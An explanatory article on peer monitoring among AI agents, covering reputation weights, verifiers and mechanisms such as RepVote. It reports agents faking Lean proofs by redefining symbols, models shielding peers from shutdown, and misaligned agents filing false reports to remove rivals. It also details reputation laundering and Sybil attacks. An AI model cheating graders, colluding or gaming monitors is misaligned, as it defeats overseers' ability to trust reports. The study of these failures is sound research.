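# Weighted reports and privileged verifiers in peer monitoring among AI agents

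## What is peer monitoring, and why would some monitors count for more?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and checks the result. Companies now run many agents in one shared system, where the agents split up work, message each other and write to common files. In peer monitoring, these agents also watch one another and report violations of the system's rules. The usual reason for using it is that a large group of agents produces more than human supervisors can read, while the agents already look at each other's work.

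Many designs for peer monitoring give some agents more influence than others. Reports from an agent with a good record may count for more than reports from a newcomer. Some agents may also have powers that others lack, such as judging whether a report is true or removing another agent from the system.

### One report, from observation to sanction

Suppose forty agents maintain a company's software, and the rules forbid tampering with tests. Agent B cannot get a program to pass a test, so it deletes the test and marks the task complete.

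Agent A is working in the same files and notices that the test is gone. A is acting as a *monitor*, an agent that observes other agents and may report on them. What a monitor can see depends on the system, but it can usually read shared files and public messages and not another agent's private notes.

A then files a *report*, a claim that a named agent broke a rule. The claim may be wrong, for example, if the test was obsolete and B had permission to delete it. A report against an agent that broke no rule is a *false report*, whether it is an honest mistake or a deliberate lie by a misaligned agent.

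Next comes combination. Agent C has also reported B, and agent D, who looked at the same files, has reported nothing. The system needs one figure from all this. It could count the reports. It could also use each monitor's *reputation*, a score that estimates from the monitor's record how reliable it is, and derive from it a *weight*, which is how much that monitor's report or vote counts. The simplest weighted total for B is

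$$S_B = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if monitor $i$ reported B and 0 if it did not, and $w_i$ is the monitor's weight. If A has weight 0.8, C has 0.3 and D has 0.5, B's total is 1.1. A system that acts at a total of 1 would act. The sum takes for granted that A and C looked separately. If C merely copied A, or if the two arranged their reports between them (*collusion*), the second report adds nothing to the evidence but still adds 0.3 to the total.

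During verification, a *verifier* decides whether the report about B is true. The verifier may be a person, another model, a trusted agent or a program that compares versions of the file. The last step is a sanction, which may be a warning, lost credit, narrower permissions or removal. Most reputation schemes also add the verdict to the records of A and C, raising a monitor's standing if its report is confirmed and lowering it if the report is rejected.

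### Weight, privilege and what a weight decides

Weight is a matter of degree. A monitor with weight 0.8 counts for more than one with weight 0.3, but enough monitors with low weights can outweigh it. A *privilege* is a power that only some agents hold, such as judging reports or removing agents, and no number of ordinary reports can substitute for it. A high enough weight can amount to a privilege. If the system acts when the weights of the reports total 1, an agent whose weight reaches 1 can trigger the action alone, so it holds a privilege in practice although nobody granted it.

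The harm a mistaken weight can do also depends heavily on how the weighted total is used. In some designs, the total only decides which reports the verifier checks first. A mistaken weight may then waste a check or leave a true report unread, but nobody is convicted on the total alone. In other designs, B is found guilty and sanctioned once the total against it passes the threshold. A mistaken weight can then lead to the removal of an innocent agent, with no later step to catch the error.

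People often call both kinds of design "reputation-weighted reporting". But the argument that weighting is safe because a verifier looks at every serious case applies only to weights that decide what gets checked.

### The DeepMind swarm

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a case from September 2026 in which agents observed and reported, but no mechanism acted on their reports. The researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. According to the technology site tbreak, all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core prompts, apart from a randomised mathematical persona. Agents that run on the same underlying model form a *clone group*.

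The program that graded submissions searched each file for banned keywords, compared the fixed parts with a template and confirmed that the code compiled. It did not verify that the code proved the intended theorem. The first accepted submission permanently locked a problem, and the platform copied every accepted file into a library that all the agents could read. The agents could also post on a public board and message each other privately. Their instructions forbade cheating and threatened zero credit, but The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out that only the grader enforced this.

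In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then an agent named prover-theta found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, making an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The grader accepted the result, which spread through the library. Other agents looking for good techniques worked out the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, all 34 remaining problems had fake proofs.

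Press accounts give the same breakdown of the 100 agents. Nine exploited the flaw, five held back at first but later cheated, 24 became whistleblowers, and 62 never noticed. Clark (2026) explains the conversions in *Import AI 472*, reporting that honest agents kept losing problems to cheats who had put in a fraction of the effort, and that some saw fake proofs pass and concluded that the threat in their instructions was empty.

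The whistleblowers acted without being asked. An agent called prover-beta examined the library after losing a hard problem, warned three peers by private message, filed bug reports and stopped work in protest. Another, prover-rho, built a test file, confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Several agents proposed repairs, such as checking the final theorem against the original statement in an isolated environment. None of this helped, and Kumari (2026) explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the whistleblowers could not remove a fake proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. Their complaints went to an unwatched feedback channel, which the researchers read afterwards.

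So observation and reporting worked, at least for a quarter of the swarm, but no mechanism combined the reports. The only verifier was the program that kept accepting the fakes, and it held a large privilege, since its verdict alone locked a problem and put a file in the library. The case also shows that the effect of a report depends on whether it is counted as a vote or checked as evidence. The 24 whistleblowers would have lost a majority vote of all 100 agents, but a single report to a verifier able to inspect the code would have been enough, because anybody could reproduce the flaw.

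This single uncontrolled run shows that agents built on one model, under one set of rules, can split into cheats and whistleblowers without outside prompting. The Next Web and tbreak both report that the split recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not due to chance. But the researchers had no matching swarm in which whistleblowers could take down proofs or a person answered complaints, so we cannot tell from this run whether either change would have stopped the cheating. Its percentages also do not carry over to other models, tasks or incentives. At least one whistleblower, prover-phi, guessed that the problems were there to test for exploitation, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

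The run's weakest evidence is about whether agents report honestly. An accusation in this swarm had no consequences for the accused, so no agent had much to gain from making a false one. If reports could remove a competitor in a race where the first solver takes the problem, a cheat would have an obvious reason to accuse other agents.

The DeepMind researchers borrow from Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. They call for graduated sanctions, ways to resolve disputes and a say for participants in the rules. They also want to keep the communication channels open. According to the Indian Express, they contrast their swarm with the agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face earlier in 2026, which coordinated through improvised side-channels. In the DeepMind swarm, the whistleblowers caught the exploit because it spread through channels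 visible to all.

### Why not count every monitor equally?

Monitors differ in skill. Even in a clone group, 62 agents missed what 24 others found, although some of that gap was surely luck in who opened the library. The gap would probably be wider in a system that mixes strong and weak models.

Monitors may also differ in honesty. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven leading models in spring 2026. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that their results suggest an agent supervising another may misjudge its work if a bad review could get the other agent shut down. Dawn Song, who led the study, warned that oversight breaks down if monitors shield their peers. Critics cited in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) think the results may reflect how the researchers structured the experiment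 more than cooperation among models. Their objection concerns how common such shielding is, but a designer who cannot rule it out still has a reason to track which monitors report faithfully.

The third consideration is that human review is limited, so somebody has to choose what to check. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind proposal for governing large networks of agents, warn that the volume of interactions could make human verification practically infeasible. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, recommend human review of consequential actions and accept that it reduces speed and scale.

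In a hypothetical example, monitors file 100 reports a day and the verifier has time to check 20. Half the reports come from monitor X, which is right nine times in ten, and half from monitor Y, which is right one time in ten. If the verifier picks 20 reports at random, it will find about 10 real violations, but if it gives X's reports more weight and checks 20 of those instead, it will find about 18.

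The same example also shows the drawbacks of giving some monitors more weight. Y's five true reports a day now go unread, and Y gets no chance to show that it has improved. More seriously, whoever controls X controls what the verifier sees. X can fill the whole queue with plausible reports about minor offences, so violations by its allies never come up. The verifier may judge all 20 cases correctly and still miss the violations that matter. If the weights decide verdicts, X can also remove agents.

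An agent, or the party behind it, may try to gain this kind of influence in order to misuse it. One way is to earn a good record first. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust over time and defects when the stakes are highest. Another is a *Sybil attack*, in which an attacker runs many identities that vouch for each other. A third is *capture*, in which an attacker influences an existing verifier until it serves some of those it is meant to check. Counting all reports equally does not solve the problem, because an attacker with many identities then gets many votes. But weighting reports unequally creates a few positions with much more influence than the rest, and an attacker needs to gain only one of them.

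### What two policy documents ask of reputation systems

Tomašev and colleagues start from the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one model. They want such networks to run as controlled markets, in which each agent has a persistent cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner. Reputation systems should resist Sybil attacks and other manipulation, and accurately reflect how trustworthy an agent has been. If an agent breaches trust, the market should rapidly block it by revoking its credentials, freezing its assets and flagging its history for investigation. Agents that take on high-stakes tasks should first deposit a bond, which they lose if an independent AI overseer verifies malice or negligence.

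That list is demanding, and "manipulation-proof" describes a goal more than a method. The proposal also relies on privilege, since the AI overseer decides who forfeits a bond and AI judges return pass-or-fail verdicts on whether an agent fulfilled its contract. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the judges themselves need protection from manipulation, and say that independent bodies should supply them under strict performance assessment. Fast blocking raises a similar problem, because a quicker block leaves less time to verify the report behind it and gives more power to whoever can trigger it.

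The Australian report, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sets out what a reputation system would need in order to work, though it makes no policy recommendations. Identities must persist, or an agent with a bad reputation can return under a new name. In open environments, where no authority governs all the agents, the system must resist Sybil attacks. It must also correct for bias in language models, which tend to overrepresent praise and underrepresent criticism when they summarise what agents say about each other. Reid and colleagues therefore want platforms to reward negative reporting and to keep the reputation system open to audit. In peer monitoring, rewarding negative reports will draw out some true reports that would otherwise go unmade, but also some false ones.

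Both documents treat reputation mainly as a guide to whom an agent can safely deal with, but an agent with a poor reputation can still make an accusation worth believing. Clark notes that in the DeepMind swarm, converts such as prover-zeta joined in the cheating and also submitted technical disclosures of the flaw. A score for good conduct would have lowered those agents' standing just when their reports were useful. The Australian authors found no deployed reputation system that met either of their two requirements for open environments, Sybil resistance and a correction for praise. They add that meeting both would require a cross-platform agreement, which no single operator has the standing to bring about.

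## How is a monitor's track record turned into a weight?

To turn a track record into a weight, the system first estimates how reliable the monitor is, then decides how much a report from a monitor of that reliability should count. How it estimates reliability depends mostly on the available evidence. It may have a verifier's verdicts on past reports, or only the monitors' own verdicts to compare, or only the agents' opinions of each other.

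### Counting confirmed and rejected reports

The simplest record is a tally. If a verifier has confirmed $r$ of a monitor's reports and rejected $s$, the obvious estimate of its reliability is $r/(r+s)$, but that gives a perfect score to a monitor with a single confirmed report. The Beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002, avoids this by adding imaginary outcomes to the tally. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the score is

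$$\hat p = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The name comes from the Beta distribution, which describes the uncertainty about an unknown success rate after a given number of successes and failures. The score is the mean of that distribution. A newcomer gets 0.5, a monitor with one confirmed report gets 0.67, and a monitor with eight confirmed reports and one rejected gets 0.82. A monitor with 80 confirmed and ten rejected has the same success rate as the previous one, but it gets 0.88 because there is more evidence.

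A plain tally counts old outcomes as much as new ones, so a monitor with 100 confirmed reports could file 100 false ones before its score fell to 0.5. Many systems therefore multiply the old counts by a decay factor before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, the counts level off at a total of ten, and the same monitor drops below 0.5 after seven false reports in a row. Decay also makes the score noisier, since only the last ten or so outcomes matter much, and an honest monitor can lose its standing through a short run of mistakes.

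The tally also covers only the reports a monitor filed, not the violations it missed, which are known only if someone else finds them. The tally doesn't change while a monitor's reports go unread.

### The best weight for a known accuracy

Suppose each monitor inspects agent B and votes guilty or innocent. Monitor $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whether B is guilty or not, the monitors make their errors independently, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. A guilty vote from monitor $i$ is then $p_i/(1-p_i)$ times as likely if B is guilty as if B is innocent. Because the errors are independent, these ratios multiply across monitors, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The best rule is to convict when

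$$\sum_{i \text{ votes guilty}} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;>\; \sum_{i \text{ votes innocent}} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

so the weight of monitor $i$ is $w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), a paper on councils of language models, credits the result to Nitzan and Paroush, who proved in 1982 that no other fixed rule for combining such votes is right more often.

With natural logarithms, the weight is 0 at an accuracy of 0.5, 2.20 at 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99. Below 0.5 it is negative, so a vote from a monitor that is usually wrong counts as evidence for the opposite verdict. Negative weights are useful against an agent that always lies, but a liar that discovers its weight is negative can help clear an ally by accusing it, so it may be safer to set negative weights to zero.

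Substituting the Beta score into this formula gives a weight of $\log\frac{r+1}{s+1}$. A newcomer's weight is $\log 1 = 0$, so its reports have no effect until it has a record. Starting newcomers with more imaginary successes than failures would give them some influence, but it would give the same influence to every new identity an attacker creates.

If one monitor has accuracy 0.9 and four have accuracy 0.6, the first has weight 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, or 1.62 together. The first monitor therefore decides every case alone, and the group is right 90% of the time. In an equal vote, the group is right when at least three of the five monitors are right, which happens 79% of the time. Weighting the votes therefore raises accuracy by 11 percentage points.

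If the first monitor turns hostile and always votes for the wrong verdict but keeps its weight, the group's accuracy falls to 0. With equal votes, the group would still be right 48% of the time. Weighting is therefore more accurate overall as long as the chance that the first monitor is hostile in a given case is below about one in five. But this comparison treats all cases as equally important, and a hostile monitor would save its wrong votes for the cases where they do the most damage.

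Some systems use the reliability score itself as the weight. Here that would give the first monitor a weight of 0.9 and the other four a combined 2.4, so the result would always match the equal vote. A hostile expert could not override the other monitors, but the group would also gain nothing from an honest expert's greater reliability.

Peer monitoring differs from the textbook setting in two ways. First, violations are usually rare. If one inspected agent in 100 has broken a rule, the total should start at $\log(1/99) = -4.60$, and a single guilty vote from the 0.9 monitor raises the chance that B is guilty to only about 8%. Second, filing no report is not equivalent to voting innocent. If a monitor catches 30% of violations and wrongly accuses 1% of innocent agents, its report should get a weight of $\log(0.30/0.01) = 3.40$, but its silence should get only $\log(0.70/0.99) = -0.35$. By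 this measure, the 62 agents in the DeepMind swarm that noticed nothing were weak evidence against the 24 that noticed something.

The formula also changes when there are more than two possible answers, as when monitors must say which of forty agents deleted a test. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) derives the weight $\log\frac{p\,m}{1-p}$, where $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers. A monitor that names the right agent only 30% of the time has a weight of 2.82, because its wrong guesses are spread over 39 agents, while correct guesses all name the same one. The formula assumes that wrong guesses are spread evenly, which is false if several monitors set out to frame the same agent.

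### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the truth

Often no verifier has settled the past cases. Dawid and Skene faced this problem in 1979 with medical records in which clinicians had given different answers about the same patient. Their method starts with something like a majority vote on each case and estimates each monitor's reliability from how often it agrees with the result. It then repeats the vote, weighting monitors by their estimated reliability, rescores them against the new verdicts, and continues until nothing changes. The full version estimates separate error rates for guilty and innocent cases, so it can show that a monitor misses many guilty cases but seldom accuses wrongly.

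Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, describes a simpler version in which the score is a Beta tally made of fractions:

$$\alpha_i = \alpha_0 + \sum_q b_q(y_{iq}), \qquad \beta_i = \beta_0 + \sum_q \bigl(1 - b_q(y_{iq})\bigr)$$

Here $y_{iq}$ is monitor $i$'s answer on case $q$, $b_q(y_{iq})$ is the current probability that this answer is right, and $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are the numbers of imaginary successes and failures. If $b_q(y_{iq})$ is 0.8, the answer adds 0.8 to the monitor's successes and 0.2 to its failures.

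Agreement is good evidence only if the monitors err independently, and agents built on the same model often don't. Berti-Equille ran thirteen agents, built on five base models, on multiple-choice exam questions. The largest group was six agents built on one weak model, with accuracies between 43% and 49%. The standard estimators ranked this group as the most reliable because its members agreed.

On three of the four benchmarks, using 20 labelled questions to pick the best agent beat every method Berti-Equille tried for combining answers. A monitoring system that can verify even a few reports should probably rely on those before it relies on agreement among agents.

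### EigenTrust

In other systems, agents have no common cases to compare and know only how their own dealings with each other went. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where malicious peers passed off fake files as real ones (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003). It combines the agents' opinions of each other, weighting each opinion by the trust placed in the agent that gave it.

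Each peer $i$ takes the number of good downloads it has had from peer $j$ and subtracts the number of bad ones to get $s_{ij}$. It replaces negative values with zero and divides by the total, so that its trust in all other peers adds up to 1:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}$$

The division stops a malicious peer from giving its allies arbitrarily high scores. Peer $i$ can then ask the peers it trusts for their opinions and weight each answer by that trust, then ask the peers they trust, and so on. Continued long enough, this gives every peer the same list of global trust values. The final algorithm computes the list by repeating

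$$t^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{T} t^{(k)} + a\,p$$

where $t$ is the list of trust values and $C$ is the table of all the $c_{ij}$. The vector $p$ divides a fixed share of trust among a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and $a$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of that share.

The pre-trusted peers provide the starting values, and a peer that trusts nobody else trusts them by default. Their fixed share of the trust, $a$, also prevents colluders who trust only each other from collecting all of it. Suppose P is pre-trusted and trusts only A, while A gives 90% of its trust to P and 10% to a malicious peer M. M and its partner N trust only each other. If $a = 0$, some trust passes from A to M in every round and never returns, so M and N end up with all of it. If $a = 0.2$, they end up with 15%, but this would rise to 58% if the designers had mistakenly pre-trusted M equally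 with P.

Kamvar and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest choosing very few pre-trusted peers. They report that in simulations the system remained effective with up to 70% of the peers in a malicious collective. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues later agreed that EigenTrust handles three natural attacks well, but found that it does poorly when two kinds of malicious peer work together.

Using EigenTrust values to weight reports also has problems. The values add up to 1 across the network, so they rank peers but do not estimate how often each one is right, and they cannot be used in the log-odds formula. The algorithm also assumes that a peer that supplies good files will give honest opinions of others, but prover-zeta's disclosures show that good conduct and honest reporting do not always go together. *Reputation Aggregation in Peer-to-Peer Network Using Differential Gossip Algorithm*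 (Gupta and Singh, 2012) objects to any single global score, because a peer may treat some partners well and others badly.

### How language-model systems learn weights

Three systems from 2025 and 2026 apply these ideas to language-model agents. In all three, the agents answer test questions, and an agent's track record is based on how good its answers were. None of the systems involves accusations of misconduct.

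Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, mostly ran teams of five agents, three of which had instructions to inject subtle errors. Each agent starts with a credibility of, for example, 0.5. After each question, a separate judge model, GPT-4o mini, grades the team's answer with a reward $r$ between −1 and 1 and estimates agent $i$'s contribution $k_i$ to it. The credibility $C_i$ then changes to

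$$C_i \leftarrow C_i\,(1 + \eta\, k_i\, r)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. An agent that contributed a lot to a bad answer loses the most. A coordinator model then writes the next answer with the agents' credibility scores in front of it.

Adding scores nearly always raised the coordinator's accuracy. The change ranged from −7 to +51 percentage points, depending on the model, the benchmark and how the agents were connected. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, agents running Qwen 2.5 improved from 65% to 75.5%. But a plain majority vote did better still on GSM8K, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to errors in dividing up the credit. Some of the adversarial agents also helped by drifting towards the right answer during discussion, which a determined attacker would not do. The quality of the weights depended on the judge's verdicts, and when a much weaker model replaced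 the judge, the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that a judge strong enough to give good verdicts might do better answering the questions itself.

In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent has its own auditor instead of relying on a central judge. The auditor is a language model that marks every message from a peer as acceptable or not. The agent uses these marks to update a Beta score of the peer's misbehaviour, with a decay factor of 0.9, and stops sending work to any peer whose score reaches 0.7. It also keeps a separate score of how far it trusts each peer's testimony about others.

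The agent can also ask witnesses for their own scores of the peer. It compares each witness's score with its current opinion, allowing for the uncertainty in both. If the gap is too large, it lowers its rating of that witness and ignores the testimony, unless it already trusts the witness. It adds accepted testimony to the tally at reduced weight, so that hearsay does not outweigh direct experience.

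Li and colleagues tested this on 153 exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many subjects. With two honest agents and three whose prompts told them to lie, accuracy was 83.0% with reputations and 33.3% without. With no liars, it was 88.2% with reputations and 86.9% without. In a rival system run by a central planner, an attack on the planner alone cut accuracy from 84.3% to 13.7%. But the auditors ran on a model that could answer 82% of the questions unaided, so they could usually tell when a peer was lying. Auditors would probably do much worse with violations they couldn't recognise.

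The settings also favour established agents. If only an agent's own marks count, two bad messages in a row exclude a newcomer, but it takes twelve to exclude a peer with a long clean record. The comparison with current opinion also works against whoever first notices that a respected agent has started to misbehave, because they disagree with everyone else.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses no numerical weights. A model first reads four peers' answers to five earlier questions, without an answer key, and writes a summary of which peers seem reliable. It sees the new question and the peers' answers to it only after writing the summary. This order matters because models trained with everything in one prompt mostly ignored the history and judged the peers by how their current answers looked.

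In the harder version of the test, one peer was always right and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. When Gemini 3 Flash saw only the peers' final answers, its accuracy on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, rose from 84.4% without the peers' track records to 96.7% with them. Zhou and colleagues then reversed the roles, so that the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and a peer with a bad record gave the right one. Accuracy fell to 46.7%, far below the 85.6% the model scored with no peers. GPT-5-mini gained almost nothing from the track records but lost little in the reversal, falling from 85.6% to 81.1%. The test sets are small, but a drop of 50 points is too large to be noise. As with the hostile expert in the worked example, Gemini 3 Flash was misled because it had learned to rely on a good record.

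### Does skill carry over to new cases?

All of these methods assume that a monitor's skill on past cases carries over to new ones. A monitor that is excellent at spotting deleted tests may be poor at spotting stolen passwords, and a single score averages the two. Keeping a separate score for each kind of violation would fix this, but each score would rest on less evidence. A monitor with 20 confirmed reports and none rejected has a Beta score of 0.95 and a log-odds weight of 3.04. If those reports were spread evenly over five kinds of violation, each score would be 0.83 and each weight 1.61.

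The three language-model systems barely test this assumption. In each, the questions used to build an agent's record came from the same benchmark as the questions it then had to answer, although MMLU and MMLU-Pro cover many subjects. A monitor may face a harder change than a new subject if it builds its whole record on agents it has no stake in and then has to report on a peer it would rather shield, a possibility that Song's experiments raised.

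## How do weighted reports decide which agents are checked and removed?

The language-model systems described so far learned their weights from exam questions, and their agents could not get each other punished. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied agents that compete for rewards and can get a rival removed by reporting it. They compared five mechanisms for turning reports into removals.

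### Three competitive environments

In the social media environment, 16, 32 or 64 agents each advertise a product. Every round, 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best, and an agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. In the chatbot environment, two agents answer the same request, and the agent preferred by more of the five simulated users gets a reward of 1. In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish, and each may take up to 100 fish a round. The stock regrows by at most 225 fish a round, so 20 agents can take only about 11 each without depleting it. If the stock falls below 100, the fishery closes permanently.

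Ye and Steinhardt adapted the rules from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries. In each round, besides its main action, an agent may report any number of other agents once each, and must give a reason in its own words. A removed agent earns nothing more. Each simulation lasts up to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting with eight random seeds.

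Half the agents in each simulation are good and half are bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by finetuning (further training) Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, and trained the good agents on good advice and secure code. They made the other bad agents with three increasingly explicit prompts. In the mildest, they told agents to win at all costs. In the next, they added a hint that enforcement tools could eliminate competitors. In the most explicit, they told agents to get rivals removed by inventing reasons to report them. Three environments and four kinds of bad agent give 12 settings.

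The finetuned agents rely on emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that a model trained only to write insecure code also behaved badly in ways unrelated to code. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the kind of misbehaviour depends on the training data. Insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while incorrect advice produces models that recommend harmful things. Ye and Steinhardt mixed the two kinds of data, so we cannot tell which caused the behaviour they saw, or whether a model that became misaligned in some other way would do the same.

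### False reports that nobody trained for

Ye and Steinhardt began with the simplest mechanism, Naive, which removes every agent that anyone reports. The finetuned bad agents broke the rules much more often than the good ones, although their prompts told them to obey. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed a much larger share of false reports, and Naive removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Some of the bad agents stated their motive in their written reasoning. One reported a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". The same pattern appeared with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, so it isn't unique to Qwen.

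The finetuning data contained nothing about reporting, but in the chatbot environment the prompt may have helped agents find the strategy of reporting opponents to raise their own standing. Agents in pilot runs rarely thought about reporting, so Ye and Steinhardt told all of them, good and bad, to consider both how to climb the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a rule worth reporting. An agent could easily connect the two. The social media result doesn't depend on that instruction, so it is better evidence that the agents found the strategy themselves.

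In the fishing environment, the finetuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives. An agent that overfishes does far more damage to the others than one that doesn't, so even a selfish agent gains most by reporting the real offenders. Advertisers, by contrast, take votes from one another whether or not they follow the rules, so each gains from the removal of any rival. This explanation is plausible, but accurate reports were also easier to make in the fishing environment, because every agent could see every other agent's catch. An advertiser saw only the most popular posts, and a chatbot saw only its opponent's answer.

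In the fishing environment, prompted agents filed far more false reports than finetuned agents, even when told only to win, and under Naive most of the population was gone within three rounds. In the other two environments, prompted agents approached the finetuned agents' rate of false reports only when the prompt hinted at abuse. The number of competitors did not clearly affect how often finetuned agents filed false reports.

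All these counts depend on a judge model, GPT-5 mini, which determined after each run which agents had broken a rule. When Ye and Steinhardt compared it with a more expensive judge, the two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, and most of GPT-5 mini's errors were missed violations. A report counts as false if the judge found no violation by the accused agent, so some of the "false" reports were probably true.

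### Checked and Backfire

The mechanism called Checked verifies each report before acting on it. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the rules, the accused agent's visible actions over the last three rounds and the monitor's stated reason. It returns a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and Checked removes the agent only if the score is 1. Ye and Steinhardt chose a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as the agents because a large one would cost too much to run on every report.

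Under Checked, a monitor faces no penalty for a false report, so it can file another one next round. Repeated false reports waste the verifier's time and give it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the verifier wrongly convicts an innocent agent in 10% of checks, and its errors are independent. One false report then has a 10% chance of removing the agent, and ten have a 65% chance.

Backfire adds a penalty by removing any monitor whose report the verifier rejects. This soon removes a monitor that floods the system with false reports, but it also removes a good monitor that makes a single mistake or submits a true report that the verifier fails to recognise.

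### RepVote

RepVote keeps a Beta score for each monitor, as described in the previous section, but starts with two imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. If the verifier has confirmed $v_i$ of monitor $i$'s reports and rejected $f_i$, its reputation is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\alpha+v_i}{\alpha+\beta+v_i+f_i}, \qquad \alpha=2,\ \beta=1$$

A newcomer therefore starts at 2/3. When monitor $i$ reports agent B, the system adds $\rho_i$ to B's suspicion score $S_B$. Once $S_B$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, which Ye and Steinhardt also set at 2/3, the verifier checks B, and the system removes B if the verdict is guilty. The system then updates the reputation of every monitor that contributed to the score and resets $S_B$ to zero.

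With these settings, a newcomer can trigger a check alone, whereas it would have no influence under the log-odds weights in the previous section. RepVote can give newcomers more weight because a report only leads to a check, so a newcomer's first report can at worst waste a check or give the verifier one chance to err. A monitor whose reputation has fallen below 2/3 can't trigger a check with a single report. Two monitors with reputations of 0.4 can trigger one together, and since the suspicion score carries over between rounds, one of them could apparently do it alone by reporting B twice.

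### Reputation laundering

RepVote gives confirmed and rejected reports equal weight in a monitor's score, so a monitor can keep its score high by mixing false reports with true ones, a tactic called *reputation laundering*. If a share $p$ of its reports is false, its score settles at $1-p$, and it can keep triggering checks indefinitely as long as fewer than a third of its reports are false.

One remedy is to count each false report $k$ times. If a fraction $p$ of a monitor's reports are false, its score then settles at $\frac{1-p}{1+(k-1)p}$. Ye and Steinhardt use $k=3$, which means the monitor must keep its false reports below one in seven to stay above the threshold. This is stricter, but a launderer that stays below that rate can still file false reports indefinitely.

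EscRepVote makes each false report more expensive than the last. The first costs $k$, the second $2k$, the third $3k$, and so on:

$$\rho_i^{\text{esc}} = \frac{\alpha+v_i}{\alpha+\beta+v_i+k\,\frac{f_i(f_i+1)}{2}}$$

Suppose a monitor has four confirmed reports and no rejected ones, giving it a reputation of $6/7$, or 0.86. It then files two false reports, and the verifier rejects both.

| False reports | RepVote | Fixed penalty, $k=3$ | EscRepVote, $k=3$ |
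|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

Under RepVote, the monitor can still trigger a check alone after both false reports, but under EscRepVote it loses that ability after the first. It would need two more confirmed reports to regain it, or 14 more if it had filed both false reports.

These figures follow from a simple condition. Write $\phi(f)$ for the total penalty after $f$ false reports. With the prior used here, a monitor's reputation is at least 2/3 exactly when

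$$v \ge 2\,\phi(f)$$

RepVote therefore requires two true reports for every false one, and the fixed penalty requires six. EscRepVote requires $3f(f+1)$ true reports for $f$ false ones, which is 6 for one false report, 18 for two and 270 for nine.

Suppose a monitor files 300 reports and wants as many as possible to be false without ever dropping below the threshold. Its best plan is to file all the true ones first. The false reports and the true ones needed to offset them must total at most 300, so $f + 2\phi(f) \le 300$. The monitor can file 100 false reports under RepVote, 42 under the fixed penalty and 9 under EscRepVote. If it files only 15 reports, one for each round of a simulation, the limits are 5, 2 and 1 respectively. Escalation adds little to a fixed penalty until a monitor has a long record.

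*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) describes another kind of laundering, in which an agent uses its record at one skill to win trust at a different one. The attack works on systems that estimate an agent's ability at a new skill partly from its results at other skills, which are given reduced weight. If the agent has no results at the new skill, that weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the average and cancels out. One good result at another skill then determines the whole estimate, so limiting how much evidence an agent can accumulate from other skills does not help. Imaginary outcomes like those in the Beta score should weaken the attack, because they stay in the average at full weight while the result from the other skill has little weight.

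### Honest mistakes under escalating penalties

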